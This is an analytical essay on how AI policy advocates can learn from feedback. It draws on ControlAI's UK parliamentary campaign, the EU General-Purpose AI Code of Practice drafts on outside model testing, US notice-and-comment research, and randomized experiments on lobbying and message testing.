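Actual requests are a better test, but it takes quite a few of them. If one parliamentarian in ten is willing to sign, there is a 35 percent chance that the first ten will all refuse. The chance that everyone asked will refuse doesn't fall below 5 percent until 29 have been asked. A campaigner who softened the wording after five refusals would be reacting mostly to noise.

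Her rule about essential messages is riskier. Demanding more evidence against an idea because one cares about it protects bad ideas from early discouragement as much as good ones. Campaigners who ignored the same kind of warning and failed are probably less likely to publish what they learned. García Martínez also keeps the word because leading experts describe the risk that way and she doesn't want to change their message. That reason is about honesty, and it would hold even if the word lost the campaign signatures.

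The signatures refute the prediction that nobody would sign. The strong wording may also have worked better than a milder one, but the signatures don't show this, because no comparable group saw a milder version. The word "extinction" may have been easier to endorse than the staffers thought, because signers say only that prominent people have called extinction a risk, which is true whether or not they agree.

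### From signatures to a bill

A few parliamentarians have gone much further than signing, especially the Labour MP Alex Sobel. In his December 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, he argued for a law that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal. On 18 March 2026 he and other MPs tabled new clause 12, an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and lgonza counts 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

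Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the clause, new clause 12, which would let the government give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The House of Commons debated it with many other amendments on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on that day. New clause 12 was not among them, and the bill passed its final Commons stage. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August peers were tabling their own amendments for the bill's committee stage in the Lords, so a peer could still revive the idea.

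On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written with help from a parliamentary lawyer. It would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the steps leading to it and require the government to seek an international ban. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not back this one, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

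These steps are strong evidence that Sobel is committed, since he has spent months on the issue, but weaker evidence that his colleagues are. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so even if all 11 co-sponsors were among them, only about a quarter of the signers took this further step. Because new clause 12 never came to a vote, no MP had to defy their party to support it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that MPs often draw attention to an issue by proposing bills they expect to fail.

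The most informative reactions to meetings are therefore also the rarest. García Martínez held about 100 briefings a year, and each presumably produced some polite interest, but the campaign produced only one amendment and one bill in about two years. Introductions and signatures are the most useful reactions to record, because they require some commitment and still happen often enough to count.

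### Who agrees to a meeting?

The reader who commented on requests for text had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 and doubted that Akash's meetings meant much. The reader thought that about a fifth of the members of Congress hold more than 80 percent of the power, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to meet because their staff see as many visitors as they can, partly to make the office look influential. The reader also claimed that offices hire many staff for their skill at pretending to listen, and that real decisions depend on committee chairs, whom Akash had not mentioned.

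The reader offered no data for these claims, and admitted to having left domestic AI policy more than three years earlier and to not knowing how Congress made AI policy. But Akash agreed that committees matter a great deal, since a chair can stop a bill from reaching a vote. Most of the people Akash had met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who usually rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. Akash counted only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. Akash thought finding those four was probably most of the trip's value, but four are too few to show what kind of staffer becomes an ally.

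ControlAI's record also raises doubt about how much power the lawmakers it briefed have. lgonza found that industry had at least 530 documented meetings on AI with British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI mostly briefed backbench MPs and peers. Bills seldom pass in the British parliament without government support, so the support of 100 backbenchers may matter less than that of a few ministers.

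Even among people with equal power, those who accept a meeting differ from those who decline. Suppose that 20 percent of parliamentarians would sign after a briefing, and that they are four times as likely as the others to agree to one. Half of the people the adviser meets will then sign. ControlAI could therefore get its conversion rate of nearly one half in a parliament where four out of five members would refuse to sign. As with the personnel manager's rejected applicants, the adviser would not discover this by meeting more of the people who accept.

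Visitors who leave out or play down a risk also learn less about how people react to it. Akash rarely stressed superintelligence or loss of control over AI, listing them among many other risks, and later regretted not emphasising them more. The friendly reception was therefore mostly a response to a milder message. ControlAI mentioned extinction in the first sentence of its statement, so it learned how parliamentarians reacted to that risk, though in another country and after two more years of AI news.

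### What staff know about voters

Staff also give visitors predictions, such as that voters back home would never accept a proposal. These sound authoritative because dealing with constituents is part of the job. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) tested how well senior congressional staff know what their constituents want.

In August 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who turn an office's information into advice for its member. They asked what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The 101 respondents came from 91 offices.

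Ninety-one percent of these staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, even though support ranged from 73 to 95 percent across districts. Seventy-eight percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. If their errors had been random, about half would have guessed too high. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

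Only 9.6 percent of the people invited took part, and Democratic offices were somewhat over-represented, so the exact percentages may not hold for Congress as a whole. The survey estimates of public opinion might also be off by roughly 7 points, but on carbon limits, 72 percent of the staff were wrong by more than that. The staff's errors are too large and too one-sided for inaccurate polling to explain most of them.

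More than 80 percent of the staff called constituents' opinions or messages very or extremely important to their advice, so lack of interest does not explain the errors either. Staff also had plenty of feedback. In interviews, they described logging every call, letter and email in a database and counting how many people were for or against a bill. But those counts include only people who get in touch, who may differ greatly from those who don't. Staff in close races, who had the most to lose from misreading voters, generally did no better than the rest.

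Staff who disagreed with their constituents made larger errors, apparently because they assumed that others shared their views. Staff who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups also made larger errors. In an experiment within the survey, staff were more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents.

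A practitioner should therefore check a staffer's claim about voters against a poll, even if the same staffer is excellent at explaining how the member thinks or predicting when a committee will meet. This is another case of fractionated expertise. Practitioners may also distort the feedback they receive. García Martínez brings polls to her briefings, including one in which 79 percent of the British public supported creating an AI regulator. If a staffer tells her months later that voters want AI regulation, García Martínez may be mistaking a repetition of her own poll for independent confirmation.

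### What meetings can teach

Meetings are an excellent way to learn what objections people will raise. An objection that comes up in one meeting in ten has a 95 percent chance of coming up at least once in 29 meetings, or less than four months at García Martínez's average pace. Over 140 meetings, she would probably have heard even an objection that only one person in 50 raises. She could learn these objections without knowing why anyone signed, because people state them aloud.

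Several of the objections García Martínez heard were specific enough to prepare for. Some parliamentarians suspected that technology executives exaggerate the dangers of AI to attract investment, so she points out that scientists and former employees with no such motive have given the same warnings. One was confident that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project, and she suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Another interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem, and she now mentions practical next steps earlier.

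Akash learned just as quickly. Halfway through the two months, Akash began bringing a one-page summary, and by the end had also concluded that it would have been better to arrive with draft legislation and to write something much shorter than a policy paper of more than 20 pages.

It is much harder to learn which of two good explanations persuades more people. To distinguish a signing rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent, an adviser would need about 390 meetings with each version, or about eight years of meetings at García Martínez's pace. She advises keeping 80 percent of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, and she judges the changes by watching what holds a listener's attention. She compares this skill to tennis, which people learn by playing. She may well have acquired it, but polite listeners are good at faking attention.

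Public speeches are a better check, because García Martínez wants parliamentarians to be able to repeat the argument in their own words. In a Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban. These requests closely resemble ControlAI's. An adviser who had briefed the speaker could compare the speech with the briefing to see which points the speaker repeated, though the speaker might also have heard them elsewhere.

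These reactions can't show whether the policy is right. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she had briefed by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, so many of them had little besides the briefing to judge the proposal by. A clear and well-sourced case for a harmful policy might have won as many signatures. New clause 12, for instance, would require the government to make data centres prepare for an emergency shutdown and rehearse it. Whether that would stop a dangerous AI system is largely an engineering question, and an MP's signature is almost no evidence either way.

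## What draft texts and agency responses reveal

A practitioner who wants to change a sentence in a proposed rule can send the drafters a replacement, compare the next version with the old one to see whether they used it, and read any reasons they give. Unlike a friendly meeting, this process leaves a record that other people can check.

How much the practitioner learns depends largely on whether the drafters have to explain themselves.

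| Process | What a participant submits | When a new text appears | Whether drafters give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill amendment | Wording, through a lawmaker or their staff | Days to months later | Seldom in any detail |
| US notice and comment | Comments on a proposed rule | Often a year or more later | Yes, for significant comments |
| Request for information | Answers to an agency's questions | Months later, if ever | They have no duty to |
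| Technical standard | A change to a numbered clause | Months later | Usually, but often only to committee members |

US federal agencies make most of their binding rules through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, usually takes comments for 30 to 60 days, and later publishes a final rule with an explanation. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments, roughly those that would justify changing the rule if correct, and can strike down the rule if it does not. Commenters can therefore often learn why an argument failed.

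Participants learn much less from a request for information. The agency asks open questions before it has proposed anything, so they have no earlier text to compare with the eventual rule. Bills can change within days, but lawmakers may never say what they thought of an amendment. For example, MPs debated new clause 12, the data centre shutdown power that ControlAI helped draft, but did not vote on it.

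### Four texts in eight months

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is unusually easy to follow. It describes how companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, with legal and organisational help from the European Commission's AI Office. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk.

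Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening event on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A consultation before the first draft had drawn 427 submissions. Participants then sent 354 written submissions on the first draft. They sent 336 on the second, according to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

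The most disputed provision concerned whether companies must let outsiders test their most advanced models before release. The table follows it through all four texts.

| Text | Rule on outside testing before release | Comments due | Wait from deadline to next text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Companies ensure "sufficient" independent expert testing | 28 November | 21 days |
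| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Required only if the company lacks expertise or cannot show that the model adds no risk to those already on the market | 15 January 2025 | 55 days |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Required, with exemptions that involve internal expertise and similarly safe models | 30 March | 102 days |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Required unless a similarly safe model exists or a search finds no qualified evaluator | None | None |

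### The fight over outside testing

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs printed open questions beside the rule, asking when outside assessment before release would be unnecessary or counterproductive and who would count as an appropriate evaluator. The questions showed participants where the chairs were still undecided. Participants had two weeks to reply on a form that asked them to rate each measure. The form limited comments to 2,000 characters, according to the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024).

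The chairs explained their changes to the rule on outside assessment in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Some participants had wanted stricter rules, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Companies feared the rule would amount to government approval before release and pointed out that the field of outside assessment was still young. The chairs therefore limited the duty to certain cases and made clear that companies could disagree with their assessors. They also defined who would qualify as an assessor.

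People disagreed about whether the third draft was stricter. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that it gave companies a lot of room to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, welcomed changes that made this harder than in the second draft, but thought the safeguards as a whole were much weaker than in the first. A participant's verdict on a draft can therefore depend on which earlier version they compare it with.

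Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for mandatory assessment. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks on products such as syringes and boilers, and compared internal testing to companies grading their own exams. They would exempt a company only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

Microsoft argued the opposite in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It pointed out that the AI Act allows internal or external testing, and that there were few qualified assessors. It asked the chairs to encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and to do so only when the model posed additional risk, the company lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met.

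Neither side got everything it wanted. The final Code required outside evaluation and dropped the exemption for companies with expertise of their own, but it kept an exemption for similarly safe models. It also excused companies that looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. It gave the example of a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, which is the period Soder and Oueslati had proposed.

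### What participants could learn at each round

Within three weeks of the first deadline, participants could see which arguments about outside testing had persuaded the chairs, and the chairs gave reasons. An ML researcher waits about as long for the result of a long experiment. But the chairs warned that they might later remove suggestions they had just accepted, and that unchanged text might only mean they had not reached it yet, so a participant whose request was missing from the December text could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it.

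Unchanged text was stronger evidence by March, because the chairs presented the third draft as the basis for the last round. Participants then waited more than three months for the final result, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had listed as expected in May.

Suppose a participant predicted the outcomes of ten requests in each of the three rounds. If results within a round had an average correlation of 0.1 because the same chairs decided them all, each round would provide about five independent results, and the whole process about 16. Distinguishing 80 percent accuracy from the 50 percent expected by guessing takes about 19. So even three rounds of unusually open drafting would provide slightly too few results to show that someone was very good at predicting these chairs, and the next drafters may think differently.

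Written comments were also only one channel for influencing the text. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the chairs held dedicated workshops for model providers. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), all participants would receive minutes of those workshops. But they would not necessarily have known when companies approached national governments. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), in Germany's lobbying register, shows that Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft to the economy ministry on 8 April, nine days after written comments closed. A campaigner who saw the text shift towards industry's position could not tell which channel was responsible.

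### Whose comments change rules?

The best-known evidence that comments matter comes from US rulemaking. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001 to see whether the final rules reflected what different kinds of commenters had asked for. Businesses had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters.

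Although the study covers 1,700 comments, all the comments on a rule share one outcome, so it has only a little over 30 outcomes that could be independent. Businesses may also comment more when they sense that an agency is ready to give way, which would make their comments look more influential than they are. Earlier studies had not found the same bias toward business. Even so, when an agency makes a change that both a nonprofit and businesses requested, the nonprofit should be slow to take the credit.

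Other research is more encouraging for nonprofits. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that she had found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

A newer method relies on agencies' duty to explain their decisions. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finalises a rule, it cites the letters that informed each important change. *Comments that Count* (2026) studies corporate influence on the SEC's governance rules by using these citations to measure the influence of individual letters, as ECGI's *Does Corporate Influence Matter in SEC Governance Rulemaking* explains. Public companies that wrote letters tended to show signs of weak governance, such as a chief executive who also chaired the board. The researchers take this to mean that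 managers were protecting their own position.

A citation is better evidence of influence than a matching change, because it connects the change to a particular letter. It is still not proof, because an agency that has already made up its mind has good reason to cite letters that agree with it to help defend the rule in court.

Evidence on AI rules is thinner. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 of the organisations reportedly invited to the Code's workshops for model providers, nearly half, were US companies. This shows that they had better access, but the final rule on outside testing was stricter than the one Microsoft had requested. We don't know whether it would have been even stricter without the workshops.

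### Changes that flatter the person who asked

When many people ask for the same thing, it makes more sense to ask whether the group had influence than whether any one participant did. In the second draft, the chairs reported that all stakeholders had requested much more detail on what made an outside assessor adequate. The chairs supplied it, and would almost certainly have done so even if one participant had kept quiet. Hundreds of people could have recorded this as a success, although hardly any of them could have made a difference alone.

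Drafters also accept wording because it requires nothing new of anyone. Several participants asked the chairs to restate the main duties in the EU's directive on whistleblowers, and the chairs agreed. Companies covered by the directive already had to obey it. The restatement may have helped people find the rules, but someone who mostly makes requests like this will have a high success rate and little effect on what companies do.

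A provision can keep its wording but lose its effect because of a definition elsewhere in the document. The Code's duties to assess and reduce risks depend on a list of the risks that companies must cover. The digital rights organisation CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the chairs had left risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, off that list. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament complained that assessing such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". A campaigner against discrimination who checked only the assessment duties could have thought that they still covered it.

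Companies used the same method. Microsoft asked the chairs to move harmful manipulation from the mandatory list to a list that companies would only be encouraged to consider. The chairs kept it on the mandatory list in the final Code, so Microsoft got a clear answer about three months later.

The drafters may also have made up their minds before anyone wrote to them. The chairs said their limits on outside assessment fit their reading of the AI Act. If they had read the Act that way from the start, a company making the same legal argument would have got the change it wanted without causing it. Another political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, Rachel Augustine Potter, found that US agencies facing pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and allow less time for comment. A short comment period can therefore be a sign that an agency does not want to be persuaded,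 although the Code's chairs also had a legal deadline to meet.

Comparing drafts carelessly can also hide successes. Some participants suggested that a measure on preparing for serious incidents belonged elsewhere, and the chairs then moved it to the commitment on companies' safety frameworks. Anyone who reread only the incident section would have concluded that the chairs had deleted it.

### A test for adoption and influence

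Adoption means that the new text contains the requested change and the change has the intended effect. Influence means that the text would have been different without the request. The table compares Soder and Oueslati's proposal with the drafts to test adoption and influence separately.

| Question | What it tests | The four-week search |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new text contain the change? | Adoption | Largely, since a call open for 20 business days is the Code's example of a search |
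| Does it have the same effect once definitions and exemptions apply? | Adoption | Only partly, because similarly safe models are also exempt |
| Had the drafters already written something similar? | Influence | Yes, the second draft excused companies that searched in good faith and found nobody |
| Did others ask for the same thing? | Influence | Many wanted mandatory testing, but perhaps few proposed four weeks |
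| Do the drafters' reasons match the request? | Influence | The Code does not say where the period came from |

Their proposal partly passes the test of adoption, but the evidence that it influenced the Code is weak. The best evidence is that both specify four weeks, and its strength depends on how likely the chairs were to choose that number without the proposal.

A submission's influence on a draft is easier to detect when its wording is unusual. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a submission influenced the length of a search period, and an 80 percent chance that the drafters would copy its number if it did. If the submission proposed four weeks, and the drafters had a 25 percent chance of choosing that length on their own, finding four weeks in the draft raises the probability of influence from 10 to 26 percent. If it proposed 23 days, which they had only a 1 percent chance of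 choosing on their own, a match raises the probability to 90 percent. However, drafters can copy a phrase without accepting the argument behind it.

Before sending anything, a practitioner should answer part of the test by writing down the exact change they want, a case that should come out differently because of it, and the probability that the drafters would make it anyway. Otherwise, once the new text appears, they may be tempted to remember the change as inevitable or as the result of their own effort.

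A stronger test would have the practitioner withhold a random subset of requests, then compare how often drafters adopted the sent and withheld changes. If drafters adopted 40 percent of the sent changes and 30 percent of the withheld ones, the difference would suggest influence. But detecting that difference reliably would take about 356 requests in each group, and few advocates would withhold hundreds of changes they believed in. The side-by-side comparison can rule out many false claims of influence, but it can't prove the remaining ones.

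### When nobody answers

The feedback loop stops at the second step if the drafters never publish a text. In the summer of 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon released 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the speed of the reply astonished him, but that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

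On 30 October, 84 days after the request, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records* (2026) lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" among them. The office withheld it under exemptions that included those for classified information and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

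Someone who had urged the administration to include a particular test now knows the framework's title, date and length, but not whether it includes the test. If officials would have withheld the text whether or not they took the advice, the refusal is no evidence either way. The practitioner should therefore record the outcome as unknown. Recording a success would be arbitrary, and so would recording a failure, which could also lead them to abandon an approach that worked.

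Companies that take part in the testing presumably know what the framework requires. They can learn from it while outside advisers cannot, so secrecy also widens the gap in experience between the two groups.

### Is the exchange with researchers too slow?

Some people in AI safety argue that the main obstacle to good AI rules is poor communication between technical researchers and policymakers. On this view, think tanks and advocacy groups carry findings to officials, but researchers hear little back about which measurements or tools a rule would need. As a result, officials struggle to judge what is technically possible, and researchers don't build the tools and measurements officials need.

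This complaint applies well to the American testing framework. Researchers outside government cannot work on improving the required tests without knowing what they are. Only half of the complaint applies to notice and comment, because agencies do answer researchers' arguments but may take more than a year.

The EU Code is a counterexample on both counts. Its chairs, who included technical researchers, asked technical questions in the draft itself, such as how to tell whether an evaluation was thorough enough and how companies could monitor models that anyone can download and run. They published a new draft three weeks after comments closed. California's expert group on frontier AI, whose work shaped SB 53, ran a similar exchange in about three months. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group published a draft in March 2025, received over 60 submissions,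 and explained in the final report how it had used them. At least a quarter of the submissions came from academics.

But the Code's first comment period lasted only two weeks. In the study by Si and colleagues, carrying out one idea took more than two and a half working weeks. Most researchers could therefore give the chairs only knowledge they already had. AI agents can now finish some experiments within days, so a researcher might test a narrow question within a comment period of that length.

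Faster exchange would settle only part of the dispute over outside testing. Microsoft, like Soder and Oueslati, considered the field of outside assessment immature. Microsoft took this as a reason not to require outside assessment, while Soder and Oueslati expected a requirement to attract new assessors. Researchers could count the qualified assessors within weeks, but they could find out whether a requirement would produce more only after it had been in force for some years.

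## How to add feedback that policy work does not supply

Practitioners can create some of the feedback that politics does not provide. They can run experiments on messages and tactics, study decisions that nearly went the other way, and practise on questions with known answers. The table lists the main methods. Its costs and delays are rough estimates, except for the price per survey respondent, which comes from people who run election campaigns.

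| Method | Cost | Delay | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field experiment on officials | Months of planning and 100 or more officials | Weeks to two years | Beliefs about which tactic wins a meeting, a vote or a policy |
| Message test on the public | About $2.50 per respondent | Days | Beliefs about which wording persuades |
| Review of a near miss | Several days of interviews | Weeks after the event | The impression that the result was inevitable |
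| Predicting a mentor's edits | Minutes per prediction | Hours to days | Differences between the learner's judgment and the mentor's |
| Replaying past cases | About an hour per case | Minutes | Overconfidence and wrong ideas of how often policy changes |
| A job where decisions come faster | A year or more | Days to months | Judgments about procedure and people |
| Simulated respondents | Very little | Minutes | Obvious mistakes, before a real test |

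### Do emails and calls change votes?

An experiment provides the comparison that an ordinary campaign lacks. If organizers randomly choose which legislators hear from their constituents, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in their votes is an estimate of the messages' effect.

The communication researcher Daniel Bergan tried this in New Hampshire with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's email software sent its supporters' messages to only one. Each legislator in that group got about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns. Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

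That is a very large effect for three emails, and the trial was small. With 60 legislators in each group and half of the control group in favour, a raw difference would have to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. A true effect of 10 points would have reached significance only if the trial had measured it at nearly twice its real size. Adjusting for legislators' earlier votes can reduce the margin of error, but small trials that find an effect still tend to exaggerate it.

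A follow-up in Michigan found a smaller effect. In 2011 a consulting firm phoned constituents, described an anti-bullying bill and put those who agreed to help straight through to their legislator's office. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the calls raised legislators' support for the bill by 11 to 12 points. Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. But the trial split 148 legislators among four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

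Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues than on bullying, which got little media coverage and on which the parties had no clear positions. Cluverius's survey of state legislators, which National Affairs summarises, is more discouraging. The number of messages had no effect on legislators' responses on prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The survey measured answers rather than votes, but it suggests that mass email may have become less effective since Bergan's first trial.

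*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the two trials to estimate that the median cost of changing the outcome of one vote is $440,000 in Michigan's legislature and $58 million in Congress. It concludes that a federal version of SB 53 would probably be worth that much. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and its 90 percent range for Michigan runs from $31,000 to $3.8 million. AI regulation is also far more prominent now than bullying was in Michigan, and neither trial shows how much that matters.

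### When lobbyists ran the trial

Trials with lobbyists have been less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a Southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in person, each on four bills chosen at random from 16. Those legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills chosen for them, while the control group cosponsored 16.3 percent of theirs. In a Northern state, a college's lobbyist and later the president of a trade association emailed legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any legislators did, whether or not they were sent the information.

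None of the four effects differed reliably from zero. In the last trial, nobody in either group tweeted, so the standard error was zero. This overstates the trial's precision, because if 3 percent of the 96 legislators contacted had been inclined to tweet, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing no tweets.

The Southern trial also shows how a raw comparison can mislead. A legislative staffer gave a different group of legislators the same information as the veteran, and they cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills, 10 percentage points more than the control group. But by chance, two popular bills had gone disproportionately to the staffer's group. Adjusting for this cut the estimate to 4 points, with a plausible range from −2 to 10. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators may trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. An earlier trial with the same staffer supports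 that conclusion, but this one is too imprecise to settle whether it is right.

A lobbyist might object that these trials left out the most important part of the job. The bills were largely final, so the trials could not measure influence on drafting. The Northern trials also excluded party leaders, in the first case because the lobbyist could not risk leaving a leader uncontacted. Experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the most important legislators. The setting may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

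### Who gets a meeting

Access is easier to test than influence, because an office either grants a meeting or doesn't, usually within weeks. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a ban on a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices to each meet with about a dozen local CREDO members. They had all donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this in only a random third of its requests. In the rest, it called them constituents.

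| Most senior person the group met | 64 offices told about donors | 127 offices told about constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 48.4% | 43.3% |

The top row represents only eight offices against three, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. Someone who believed that senior officials treat donors like everyone else could have corrected that belief in one summer. The trial provides almost no evidence about whether meetings change policy. The same proportion of legislators in each group cosponsored the bill during the trial, nine in total, and several of the nine had never answered the request.

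An AI policy group could randomise its own requests in the same way, for instance by mentioning a local employer in half of them. But the number of offices limits the size of the trial, whereas an ML researcher can run more seeds. If half of the offices normally granted a meeting, even a trial that used all 435 seats in the House of Representatives would reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more.

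### Whether officials act on evidence

Local governments are numerous enough for randomized experiments. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports one involving 1,818 Brazilian municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities were sending them, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

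The random invitations were essential because younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend. An organiser who compared attendees with absentees might have attributed existing differences between them to the session.

The result is still less certain than you might expect from a trial this large. A 10-point effect on those who attended is only about 4 points when averaged over everyone invited, and a plain comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Reminder letters are also cheap and easy to send, so we can learn little from their uptake about whether a government would adopt a costly AI rule on the strength of good research. Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked equally well.

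In a separate experiment, they showed 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the findings, and they were willing to pay more for the results of larger studies. But about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. A practitioner who briefs officials could easily ask them for an estimate before and after presenting a finding. Comparing the two would show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind that day.

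### Testing messages before using them

Election campaigns have built a feedback loop close to an ML researcher's. They upload several draft advertisements to a testing company, which shows each one to a random group of people and then asks how they would vote. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses every relevant test that one such company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because it includes the failures, it avoids the bias towards successes in published papers.

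The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Individual advertisements were often 50% more persuasive than the average, or 50% less. Hewitt and colleagues looked for features that predicted which advertisements would do well, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or a Republican messenger. They had 39 opportunities to find a feature with a consistent effect across elections, and found one. Pushier advertisements improved people's opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably win votes.

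A campaign manager who had drawn lessons from 2018 would therefore have found many of them useless in 2020. The cues were not stable, which made intuition unreliable, but a new test could still find a good advertisement for the current election. In simulations of Senate campaigns, Hewitt and colleagues found it best to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on testing. This result assumes that the differences measured between advertisements in a survey shrink proportionally when people see the advertisements on television.

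The same method would suit AI policy messages. García Martínez would need about eight years of briefings to tell a 50 percent signing rate from a 40 percent one, but a survey could detect a gap that size with 780 respondents, for about $2,000 at $2.50 each. Detecting a 5-point gap would cost about $8,000, and a 2-point gap about $49,000. Because the respondents would be members of the public, ControlAI could learn whether the word "extinction" persuades voters but might not learn whether it persuades MPs.

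Testers can also measure the wrong response. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, who emailed about 100,000 people on behalf of an environmental group. Warnings that climate change threatened people's food or health made recipients' opinions more favourable to the cause, but the food warning cut the number who signed a petition by 15 percent and the health warning cut it by 13 percent. A group that had tested only opinions would have chosen one of these warnings, even though both reduced signatures.

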